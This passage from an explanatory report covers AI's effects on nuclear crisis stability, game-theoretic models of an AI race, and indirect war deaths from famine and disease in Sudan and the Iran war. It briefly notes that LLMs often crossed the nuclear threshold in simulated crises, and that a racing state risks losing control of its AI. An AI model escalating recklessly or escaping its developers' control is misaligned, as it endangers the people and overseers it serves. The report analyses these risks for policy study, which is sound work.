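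Software could make the same inference only if its designers had anticipated it, or if its training simulations included attacks of different sizes. CSIS argues that software trained on history would treat war as unlikely, because wars are rare. That is plausible, but depends on who chooses the data. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a US government review which found that Soviet officials gave the program mainly data that confirmed their fears. VRYAN contributed to the alarm in Moscow over a NATO exercise in November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's decision. In effect, the program led Soviet leaders to think an attack more likely even before they had any warning of one.

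### More time for leaders, or automatic launch

AI could also make nuclear war less likely by giving leaders more time. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, confirming the launch takes 10, and passing on an order to retaliate takes another 10. The president has 10 minutes to decide. AI that halved the confirmation time would give the president 15. AI might also reduce false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000. If false alarms occurred on 1 day in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9% to 91%.

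A government could not verify such an improvement from experience. It would need about 82 years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 day in 10,000, and more than 8,000 years for 1 day in a million. Operators would therefore have to decide how far to trust a system without knowing how reliable it was. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new technology at first, then distrust it after failures even as it improves, and finally learn what it can do. He considers the first stage the most dangerous because automation bias is most likely then. He adds that slightly too much distrust of a system that detects missile attacks could be useful.

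Some governments may be tempted to automate nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, though experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Its supporters can argue that leaders who are sure of retaliation need not rush to launch. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build an AI version.

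Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued that states worried about their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would be the most willing to accept risky automation. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as candidates. He also thinks this worry explains Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. If he is right, a country that builds AI to track a weaker rival's launchers may make itself less safe, because the rival may respond by handing more of its launch decisions to machines, even if the tracking never works.

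A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to make a threat more believable, since a leader may back down from nuclear war at the last moment and a machine will not. To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin either warned NATO vaguely not to intervene, threatened to use nuclear weapons himself, or announced that AI would launch one automatically if NATO attacked. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024 and then 117 members of parliament.

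In the first survey, 35% of people thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Automation made a smaller difference. All three surveys gave some evidence that it made threats more believable or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, but not members of parliament, also thought that automation made accidental use more likely.

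The experiment probably overstates the benefits of automation, because it told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In a real crisis, a rival could hardly confirm that nobody was able to override it. A genuinely automatic system could also launch by mistake. If it had a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, the chance of a mistaken launch during a 100-day crisis would be about 1%. LLMs might also be poorly suited to running such a system, since they often crossed the nuclear threshold in Payne's simulated crises.

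### How experienced people react to a rival's AI

In 2023 CSIS ran two exercises to see whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. All 29 players had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised Green State, whose small ally, Orange State, had a dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave only one group an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities.

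Unknown to the players, Purple's moves followed a script. The script began with a political crisis. Purple then fired missiles at Orange's bases, killing up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. Finally, it attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

In the opening crisis, the two groups did not differ significantly in the measures they chose. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves, and nobody relied on only one. The group without information about Purple's AI wanted more diplomatic contact. Players in the other group worried that Purple's software might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI make escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun.

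With about 15 players in each group, the exercise could have detected only a large difference. It also gave both states a secure second strike, so it is weak evidence about how a state that doubted its ability to strike back would behave. Based on the later rounds, CSIS warned that armies will want to attack the networks that feed a rival's AI. Such attacks raise the danger that Posen saw in attacks on Soviet early-warning radars. If the rival has an automatic system like Perimeter, blinding it could be the most dangerous move.

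### Why a future winner cannot promise restraint

A government may feel threatened by a rival's AI long before the rival can attack. Some strategists expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The AI might invent new weapons, break into any network, or build missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon doubted this in 2025, arguing that nuclear states could defeat attempts to gain such an advantage with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that unfounded fears could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

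Fearon explained in 1995 how a shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 40 from a war and would do better to split the territory equally and get 50. But next year A will be much stronger and will have a 90% chance of winning. B will then expect nothing from a war (10 minus the cost of 10) and will have to accept almost any terms.

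A can sincerely promise today to maintain the equal split, but nothing will force it to keep that promise next year. B may therefore choose war now, from which it expects 40, over the very little it may get later. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Better intelligence would not solve it, because B can know exactly how strong A will be and still have no reason to trust the promise.

If the shift in power is small, A can get B to accept it by making a concession. If A's chance of winning rose to only 60%, B would expect 30 from a war next year instead of 40, and A could make up the difference by handing over something worth 10 now. This would not work if A gained a decisive strategic advantage, because A could then take back whatever it had given.

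*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why rivals would discount a promise of restraint from a United States that leads in AI. The penalties for breaking it, such as a damaged reputation, may look large today but trivial to a country with overwhelming power. The people in charge may also change, or their aims may change once domination is within reach.

They are more hopeful about cases where nobody is certain of the outcome. To justify striking first, a rival would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it first, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival puts each of these at 50%, it faces about a 13% chance of losing its independence this way. Measures that persuaded it to lower the last probability to 20% would cut that chance to 5%. That might be enough to make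 war with a nuclear power look worse than waiting, even if the rival were still far from certain that the United States would hold back.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect instead that rivals will not wait. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang leads AI at Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its project. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, using cyberattacks before physical attacks, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

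Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before the project becomes dangerous, and the saboteur has to know how close it is to that point. The saboteur may also have to attack repeatedly. If each cyberattack sets a project back two months and the saboteur manages one every six months, a 12-month project would take about 18 months. Bombing would do more damage but would look much more like the start of a war.

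Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the scheme would be as stable as its proponents expect. A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that it has no stable equilibrium, meaning that whatever the two sides choose, at least one would want to change its choice. The post argues that uncertainty about when and how a rival would respond makes miscalculation more likely. Even if sabotage works well, a state that expects its rival to bury or disperse its data centres next year has a reason to attack them this year.

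Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so the useful question is how to control those threats. This is a reasonable defence of inspections and remote data centres, but it does not show that the threats would deter anyone. The companies building the most advanced AI have not slowed down since the proposal appeared.

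### Would nuclear-armed rivals attack data centres?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders without evidence of the danger may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack also might not end the rival's AI programme. Above all, both countries have nuclear weapons, so the attacker would risk nuclear retaliation for bombing a building whose work looks harmless.

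No state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop that rival from growing stronger. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it.

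But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to remove weapons that it thought would shift the balance of power. They think a state might do the same if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give China and the United States another reason to fight over the island, so it could contribute to a war even if no one attacked a data centre.

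### The "suicide region"

Some models of the race suggest that fear of disaster will not slow it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Tan considers two states that could each deploy a very powerful AI. Suppose deployment costs 10. It has an 80% chance of success, which wins the deploying state the whole prize, and a 20% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 100.

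If the prize is worth 30, a state that deploys can expect a loss of 6 (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10). If it holds back and its rival deploys, it can expect a loss of 20, because it has no chance of the prize. The expected loss from the disaster is 20 in both cases, so it does not affect the choice. The state therefore deploys, although both states would have lost nothing if neither had.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Prize at which a state deploys | Prize that makes deploying worthwhile for that state | Prize that makes it worthwhile for both states together |
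|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region". A disaster ten times as bad makes this region much wider but does not make either state more careful. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not launch can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes launching less attractive.

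The race gets worse if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a state thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying first. Both states can believe that their own AI is the safer one.

One remedy Tan proposes is sharing the prize. In this example, removing the suicide region would require giving the loser 40% of the prize, or 49% if the damage from a disaster is 1,000. The winner would have to honour the bargain after winning, which brings back Fearon's commitment problem. Inspections would help while both states were far from success, but Tan expects that a state would rush out an unsafe system if it saw its rival about to succeed.

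The result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy anyway. If holding back could persuade the rival to do the same, the choice would be between losing 6 and losing nothing. A RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, which Tan discusses, covers the earlier choice of whether to race. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of being first.

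### When a pause is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be terrible for both. A state that pauses and wins does so safely. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from a disaster is measured relative to that.

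Their formulas give the following thresholds. In the two rows for unequal rivals, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Situation | A pause pays if the rival also pauses | A pause pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser keeps 30% of the prize | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
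| Equal rivals, outcome harder to predict | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Unequal rivals, the leader | Always | Above 1.4 |
| Unequal rivals, the state behind | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

If two equal rivals think a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each wants to pause if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. When the rivals are unequal, there is also a range from 1.4 to 3.6 where the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up.

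The size of the disaster matters in this model but not in Tan's, because here pausing reduces the danger. A state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. Tan's assumptions fit the last days before a rival deploys, when holding back can't change anything. Roussel and colleagues' assumptions better fit the years before that, when each state can still see and respond to the other's choices. The 15% figure is their estimate from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The model also has only two states, each choosing once.

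Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the cost of a disaster more seriously, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The perceived value of winning matters as much. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. In the table, the fear of disaster needed for equal rivals to join a pause is about twice as high when they believe the winner takes everything as when they expect the loser to keep 30%.

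## How AI-enabled war could lead to famine and epidemics

If a race for AI or a misread crisis led to a large war, most of the deaths might be indirect, caused by hunger, disease and lost services rather than by weapons. Shelling and mines keep farmers out of their fields, and traders stop driving to markets because the trip is too dangerous. A blockade keeps out food, fuel and fertiliser. People who flee often end up in crowded camps with little clean water. When power stations fail, water pumps and treatment works stop, and hospitals lose lighting and refrigeration for medicines. These harms make each other worse. A malnourished child, for example, is much more likely than a healthy one to die of an infection.

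### When hunger becomes famine

Aid agencies and governments measure hunger on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Under IPC (2025) guidance, an area is in famine, the highest phase, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day. A household can be in the "catastrophe" phase even if its area has not reached famine.

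The thresholds are very high. In a city of 100,000 people, the third is 20 deaths a day. A city of that size that lost 19 people a day would not meet it, although it would lose almost 7,000 people in a year.

War also makes famine hard to confirm, because surveyors cannot safely weigh children or count graves. FEWS NET (2024), a US government-funded early-warning network, explains that analysts can classify an area as "Famine Likely" when some data are missing but the rest point to famine. In November 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in El Fasher, a Sudanese city that a paramilitary force had besieged for about 18 months. Hunger short of famine is far more common. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) counts at least 266 million people in acute hunger, according to Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026).

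### Counting indirect deaths

The most widely used ratio of indirect to direct war deaths comes from a 2008 report for the Geneva Declaration, an agreement among governments to reduce armed violence. It found that in most conflicts since the early 1990s with good data, there were between three and 15 indirect deaths for every direct one. The report proposed four to one as a reasonable average. The ratio tends to be higher in poor countries, in long wars, and where people cannot get medical care or aid.

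Suppose a war kills 50,000 people directly.

| Indirect deaths per direct death | Indirect deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 550,000 |

*How Death Outlives War* (Savell 2023), from Brown University's Costs of War project, used the same average to reach a much larger estimate of 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths in the war zones of the years after the September 2001 attacks. The project's press release, published by Common Dreams, calls this a "rough estimate" made by multiplying direct deaths by four, so it is not independent evidence that the ratio is right. The project does not blame any single combatant for the deaths.

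*How Many Global Deaths from Arms?*, a law-review article by opponents of an arms trade treaty, rejects the Geneva Declaration's total of 740,000 deaths a year from armed violence as a "factoid". The article had a political aim, but the figures do have a serious weakness. Researchers usually estimate indirect deaths by subtracting the deaths they would have expected without the war from the deaths that occurred, and nobody can observe how many people would have died without the war.

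Estimates of how many extra deaths a war causes depend on the assumed peacetime death rate. Suppose surveys in a country of 10 million people find 1.8 deaths per 1,000 people each month. If the peacetime rate would have been 1.5, the war causes 36,000 extra deaths a year. If it would have been 1.2, the war causes 72,000. Researchers disputed the peacetime rate for the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the International Rescue Committee estimated 5.4 million extra deaths between 1998 and 2007. Critics calculated that a higher rate would cut the estimate for the last six years of that period from about 2.8 million to less than 0.9 million.

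The ratio is also a poor guide to how AI would change the number of indirect deaths. If better-guided drones killed 10,000 more soldiers at the front, 40,000 more civilians would not necessarily die of disease. If the same drones destroyed a city's power station, they might kill nobody directly and hundreds of people indirectly. The number of indirect deaths depends more on the choice of targets and the length of the war than on the number of people killed in combat.

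### Four ways AI could raise the toll

| Route | Has the harm happened? | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap long-range strikes on power, ports and grain stores | Observed | Plausible |
| Cyberattacks on utilities | Outages observed, but no known famine or epidemic | Plausible |
| Longer wars because machines replace soldiers | Long wars observed, but not for this reason | Speculative |
| Escalation to nuclear use | Not since 1945 | Speculative |

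AI could make strikes on infrastructure more effective by guiding drones through jamming. Suppose an attacker sends 20 drones at a power station and the defenders shoot down 16. If jamming leaves each of the other four with a 25% chance of hitting a transformer, the attacker can expect one hit, or three if onboard guidance raises that chance to 75%. Grid operators can repair cables in days, but a large transformer can take many months to replace.

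Strikes on food stores may do little damage to the world's food supply. In 2023 the British government said that Russian attacks had destroyed at least 280,000 tonnes of Ukrainian grain. That is about 0.01% of the world's annual cereal harvest. But attacks that stop ships from sailing can affect far more food, and a besieged town can starve if it loses a single warehouse.

AI already helps attackers research cyberattacks on utilities. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reports that an Iran-linked group used ChatGPT to study industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. The security firm CloudSEK says that in under five minutes an attacker can now list exposed American controllers with known default passwords. In May 2026 hackers sabotaged an Israeli industrial refrigeration system by programming it to fail,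 though there is no direct evidence that they used AI.

A cyberattack would probably have to cut off power or water for days to cause an epidemic, because hospitals and water works have some backup power and storage. The blackout that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 lasted up to six hours. An attack that damaged equipment, or that hit a country already short of fuel and clean water, could be much worse.

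Machines could lengthen a war by reducing the casualties that might otherwise push a government to make peace. Suppose a war kills 20,000 people directly and 60,000 indirectly each year, or 160,000 over two years. If robots halve the direct deaths each year but the war lasts five years, it kills 350,000. The evidence that casualties lead governments to make peace is mixed. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, and the war in Sudan has lasted more than three years without robot armies. Machines might also shorten a war if one side ran out of them.

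Nuclear escalation is the least certain route from AI-enabled war to famine and epidemics, but potentially by far the deadliest. AI might contribute to escalation by making second-strike forces seem vulnerable or by misinforming leaders in a crisis. Nobody has been able to check estimates of the resulting famine against an actual nuclear war.

### Power, water and cholera in Sudan

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023, and both use drones. On 16 February 2025 a projectile reportedly hit the power plant that supplies Kosti, a city south of Khartoum. The water pumps stopped, and people bought water from donkey carts. Cholera spreads through contaminated water, and a wave of cases began four days later. By 5 March the city's treatment centre had admitted 2,718 patients, of whom 92 died, according to *Thousands of cholera patients treated in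 Sudan's White Nile State* (2025) by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

MSF and Sudan's health ministry both blamed the cholera outbreak on the loss of power. In *Attack on power plant causes wave of cholera in Kosti*, Sudan War Monitor confirmed damage at the plant but could not verify what caused the fire. So there is stronger evidence that the power cut caused the cholera than that a drone caused the power cut.

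The same thing happened in the capital. Drones hit three power stations in Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, on 14 May, according to Sudan Tribune's *Drone strikes hit Omdurman power plants, trigger Khartoum blackouts* (2025). Six days later, Sudan Tribune reported that water treatment works had lost electricity and residents were drinking from shallow wells or directly from the Nile. Khartoum state recorded nearly 500 cases on 21 May alone. Late that month, the army-aligned health ministry reported more than 2,700 infections and 172 deaths across six states in seven days, with 90% of the cases in Khartoum state (Al-Monitor, 2025).

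This outbreak began before the strikes. MSF's *Sudan* (2025) reports thousands of suspected cases in Khartoum state since mid-April, a month before the attack on Omdurman, and cholera had been spreading nationally since July 2024. MSF's coordinator in Khartoum also blamed damaged health centres and the flight of medical staff. The timing and the loss of clean water make it very likely that the strikes enlarged the outbreak, but nobody has measured how many cases they caused.

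Health workers brought cholera under control in the capital. They vaccinated more than 2.24 million people in ten days, and new cases in Khartoum state fell from as many as 1,500 a day to 10 or 11, according to ReliefWeb's *Cholera spreads to all but one of Sudan's states* (2025). Better water and treatment also helped. By the time Sudan declared the national outbreak over in March 2026, 124,418 people had caught cholera and 3,573 had died, according to ReliefWeb's *Sudan declares an end to its cholera outbreak* (2026).

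That is a death rate of 2.9%, whereas cholera usually kills fewer than 1% of patients who are treated promptly. At 1%, about 1,240 people would have died, so delayed or missing care may account for roughly 2,300 of the deaths.

Drones also contributed to hunger. After a strike on a transformer station in Atbara on 25 April 2025, a blackout in River Nile state worsened shortages of fuel and bread, according to UN Geneva (2025). Attacks on Port Sudan threatened the supply of fuel that aid convoys need to reach the rest of Sudan.

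Drone strikes and cholera have both continued in Sudan. MSF's *El Obeid drone attacks* (2026) cites at least 141 drone attacks in North Kordofan state by 8 July. Some hit the main power station, fuel supplies and water points in El Obeid, the state capital. People in one camp there had little more than a litre of water each per day, compared with the usual humanitarian minimum of 15. A new cholera outbreak that began in neighbouring West Kordofan in May has killed 120 people, according to The New Arab's *120 dead in latest cholera outbreak in Sudan* (2026).

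There is no public evidence that AI guided any of these drones, and an attacker does not need AI to hit a fixed target such as a power station. Sudan's experience is therefore strong evidence that strikes by cheap drones can spread disease, but it does not show what AI adds.

### Shipping, fertiliser and food prices in the Iran war

The effects of the Sudanese strikes were mostly local, but the 2026 war with Iran disrupted supplies around the world. The Strait of Hormuz, off Iran's southern coast, normally carries about a quarter of the oil traded by sea and, according to *From gas to grain*, by the UN trade and development agency UNCTAD, about a third of seaborne fertiliser. UNCTAD counted an average of 103 ships a day in the last week of February and fewer than ten within weeks. Traffic had only partly recovered by late November, when counts ranged from an average of four ships a day to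 28, according to The National's *Shipping review shows further pain ahead* (2026). By then the UN's shipping agency had confirmed 141 attacks in the strait and the wider region, which had killed 25 seafarers.

Gas matters to farmers because factories use it to make nitrogen fertilisers such as urea. Early trade data showed natural gas exports falling by 95%, according to Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). World exports of nitrogen fertiliser fell by only about 9% in the first half of 2026, because China, the United States and others replaced part of what the Gulf lost, according to *La crise mondiale des engrais s'aggrave* (2026), a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA that cites the World Trade Organization and other bodies.

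Food prices have moved much less. Just Drinks reports the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) food price index for March, and FAO (2026) reports it for November.

| Measure | Before the war | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Ships through the strait each day | 103 | Under 10 in March, 4 to 28 in late November |
| Urea, per tonne | About $400 | Over $850 in April, $453 in June |
| FAO Food Price Index | About 125.5 in February | 128.5 in March, 132.0 in November |
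| World cereal harvest | About 3,050 million tonnes in 2025 | 3,000 million tonnes forecast for 2026 |

In April the FAO warned of a dangerous spike in food prices later in the year. By November its food price index was only about 5% above its February level and still 17.6% below its March 2022 peak, according to *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026). Good harvests and large stocks partly explain why prices rose less than the FAO had warned. Expensive fertiliser also takes time to reduce food supply, because a farmer who cannot afford it this season harvests less in the next one. The FAO says high fertiliser and fuel costs are already discouraging planting for 2027. It expects South Africa's maize area to shrink by perhaps 10%, partly because of the weather.

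Some countries are also at greater risk than world averages suggest. Sudan, Somalia and Tanzania depend heavily on Gulf fertiliser and have little money to buy it elsewhere. The UN official in charge of getting fertiliser through the strait has warned that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity, according to Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This figure is a projection rather than a count.

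AI played a large part in the American bombing of Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Maven ranked targets and proposed new ones from damage reports within minutes. But Iran disrupted shipping with missiles, drones, explosive boats and mines, methods it had developed long before the war. Recorded Future concluded that AI was not decisive in Iran's successes. As of 1 June, no public examination of downed Iranian drones had identified AI components, though Russia may have supplied some drones that had them.

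So nobody can isolate AI's contribution to the fertiliser shortage. Faster targeting might have made the opening attack larger and Iran's retaliation harsher, but Iran would probably have tried to close the strait after any attack on that scale. AI has also helped efforts to reopen the strait. In May the US Navy adopted a program that teaches underwater drones to find Iranian mines, according to the Gulf Times opinion article *The integration of AI in US military* (2026).

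### Famine after a nuclear war

The largest estimates of indirect deaths come from *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, which Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published in 2022. They began with the soot that burning cities might release. Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years because it is above the rain that would wash it out. It blocks sunlight, making the land below colder and drier.

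Xia and colleagues ran a climate model with six amounts of soot. They put the resulting weather into a crop model for maize, rice, soya and spring wheat, and modelled fish separately. They calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year if international food trade stopped. The last column gives the number of people who would starve if the survivors ate enough to stay healthy.

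| War | Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

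In these scenarios, hunger threatens nine to 18 times as many people as the weapons kill directly, and many of those at risk of hunger live in countries that took no part in the war.

Researchers disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fire after one nuclear explosion and applied the result to a war with 100 weapons. Little soot reached the stratosphere in their simulation, and they found no large effect on the climate. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area had far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Evidence from real fires supports both sides. Smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 stayed low, while smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 entered the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and it rose further.

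The estimates depend heavily on the amount of soot. If the second war in the table produced a third as much, its estimate would fall from 926 million to about 255 million. If almost no soot reached the stratosphere, most of the famine caused by cooling would not occur, though the destruction of ports and fertiliser plants could still cause hunger.

The assumption that trade stops is pessimistic for the smaller wars, because exporters might keep selling some food. Countries could also feed people the grain that now goes to livestock. But in the largest war, world calorie production falls by about 90% within three to four years, and these measures would not come close to making up the loss. Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that this extra light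 would cause thousands of deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, far fewer than the famine would cause.

### Natural epidemics and deliberate release

Most wartime epidemics spread because war crowds people into camps, interrupts vaccination and destroys the laboratories that would detect an outbreak, rather than because someone used a biological weapon. Cholera in Sudan spread this way, and so did measles in El Obeid in the spring of 2026 until a vaccination campaign controlled it. Health workers know how to stop these diseases, so the main obstacles are fighting and a lack of access and money.

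An attacker could release a disease for which no vaccine is ready. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so an anthrax attack would mostly harm those exposed to the initial release. A contagious disease could kill far more people, but the attacker could not control where it spread.

Suppose an attacker infects 100 people, and each infected person infects two others five days later. After 50 days, about 200,000 people have caught the disease. If one in 10,000 of them travels to the attacker's country, 20 infected people arrive, and each could start a new outbreak. To prevent an epidemic at home, the attacker would need to make at least half its population immune beforehand. It could hardly vaccinate so many people in secret, and the disease might change enough to escape the vaccine.

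Japan's use of biological weapons in China in 1942 harmed its own troops. Japanese forces spread cholera, plague and other diseases in Zhejiang province, then entered the contaminated areas. By a commonly cited estimate, about 10,000 of them fell ill and 1,700 died.

The risk of rebound gives most governments a strong reason not to use contagious weapons, but it would not deter a cult that wanted mass death and might not deter a regime facing destruction. A government could also release a disease because it trusted its vaccine too much. Pathogens can also escape by accident, as in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. War would make any release deadlier, because a country without working hospitals would take longer to detect it and would treat fewer of the sick.

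### Could precision and better relief save lives?

Precise weapons could reduce indirect deaths by sparing waterworks, hospitals and homes, since an attacker that can hit a bunker with one missile does not need to flatten the district around it. If AI also shortened the war, farms and clinics would recover sooner. Software could also map which pumps and hospitals depend on a substation and warn planners before they approve a strike on it.

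In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces used precise bombs and missiles to destroy much of Iraq's electricity supply, and water and sewage treatment failed. A study published the following year estimated about 47,000 extra deaths among children under five in the first eight months of 1991, though uprisings and sanctions also contributed. In 1999 NATO dropped fine graphite threads that short-circuited Serbia's power grid, and engineers restored most of the supply within about a day. Both attacks were precise, but in Iraq commanders chose to destroy the equipment rather than only disable it. Greater precision from AI will prevent deaths like these only if armies use it to avoid such targets or limit the damage to them.

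Relief agencies could use AI to forecast food shortages from satellite images, find damaged wells and decide where to send vaccines first. Khartoum's campaign, which concentrated on 12 hot spots, suggests that good targeting can achieve a lot, though there is no sign that it relied on AI. But better forecasts don't make roads safe from drone attacks. In El Obeid, insecurity and restrictions on travel permits delay MSF's teams even when they know where people are sick.

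Money is also short. The WFP needs $12.1 billion to help 91 million people in 2027, or about $133 each. If AI cut the cost per person by 10%, the same budget would reach about 10 million more people, but that would still be only about 101 million of the 266 million in acute hunger.

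## Agreements, rules and technical limits that slow escalation

Relief agencies can only reduce the harm of a war that has already started. Other restraints are meant to work earlier, by keeping a person in the decision to fire, limiting weapons, slowing a crisis or restricting the supply of AI. Most are voluntary, and the United States and Russia have both opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons.

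### Keeping a person in the decision

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do that before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, so a drone sent to destroy any tank in a particular valley within the next hour could meet the standard. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike, though people often say it does.

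The directive's stricter requirements are about development. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before forces field them. Developers must test the weapons realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Defences that a person supervises, such as a warship's guns against missiles, are exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

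The Pentagon publishes no list of these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever stopped a weapon. The directive is policy, not law, and the board that Hegseth created in January 2026 to remove barriers can waive requirements that no law imposes, apparently including these reviews.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed human control of these decisions in November 2024. The other two states are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, whose 2022 law orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

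These pledges cover only the final decision to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a state could run something similar and still say that a person decides. A state could also keep its pledge while AI interpreted the radar data, estimated the chance of an attack and drafted the president's options. No outsider can check any of this. The pledges may still help, because a government that believes its rival has not automated its launch decisions has less reason to automate its own.

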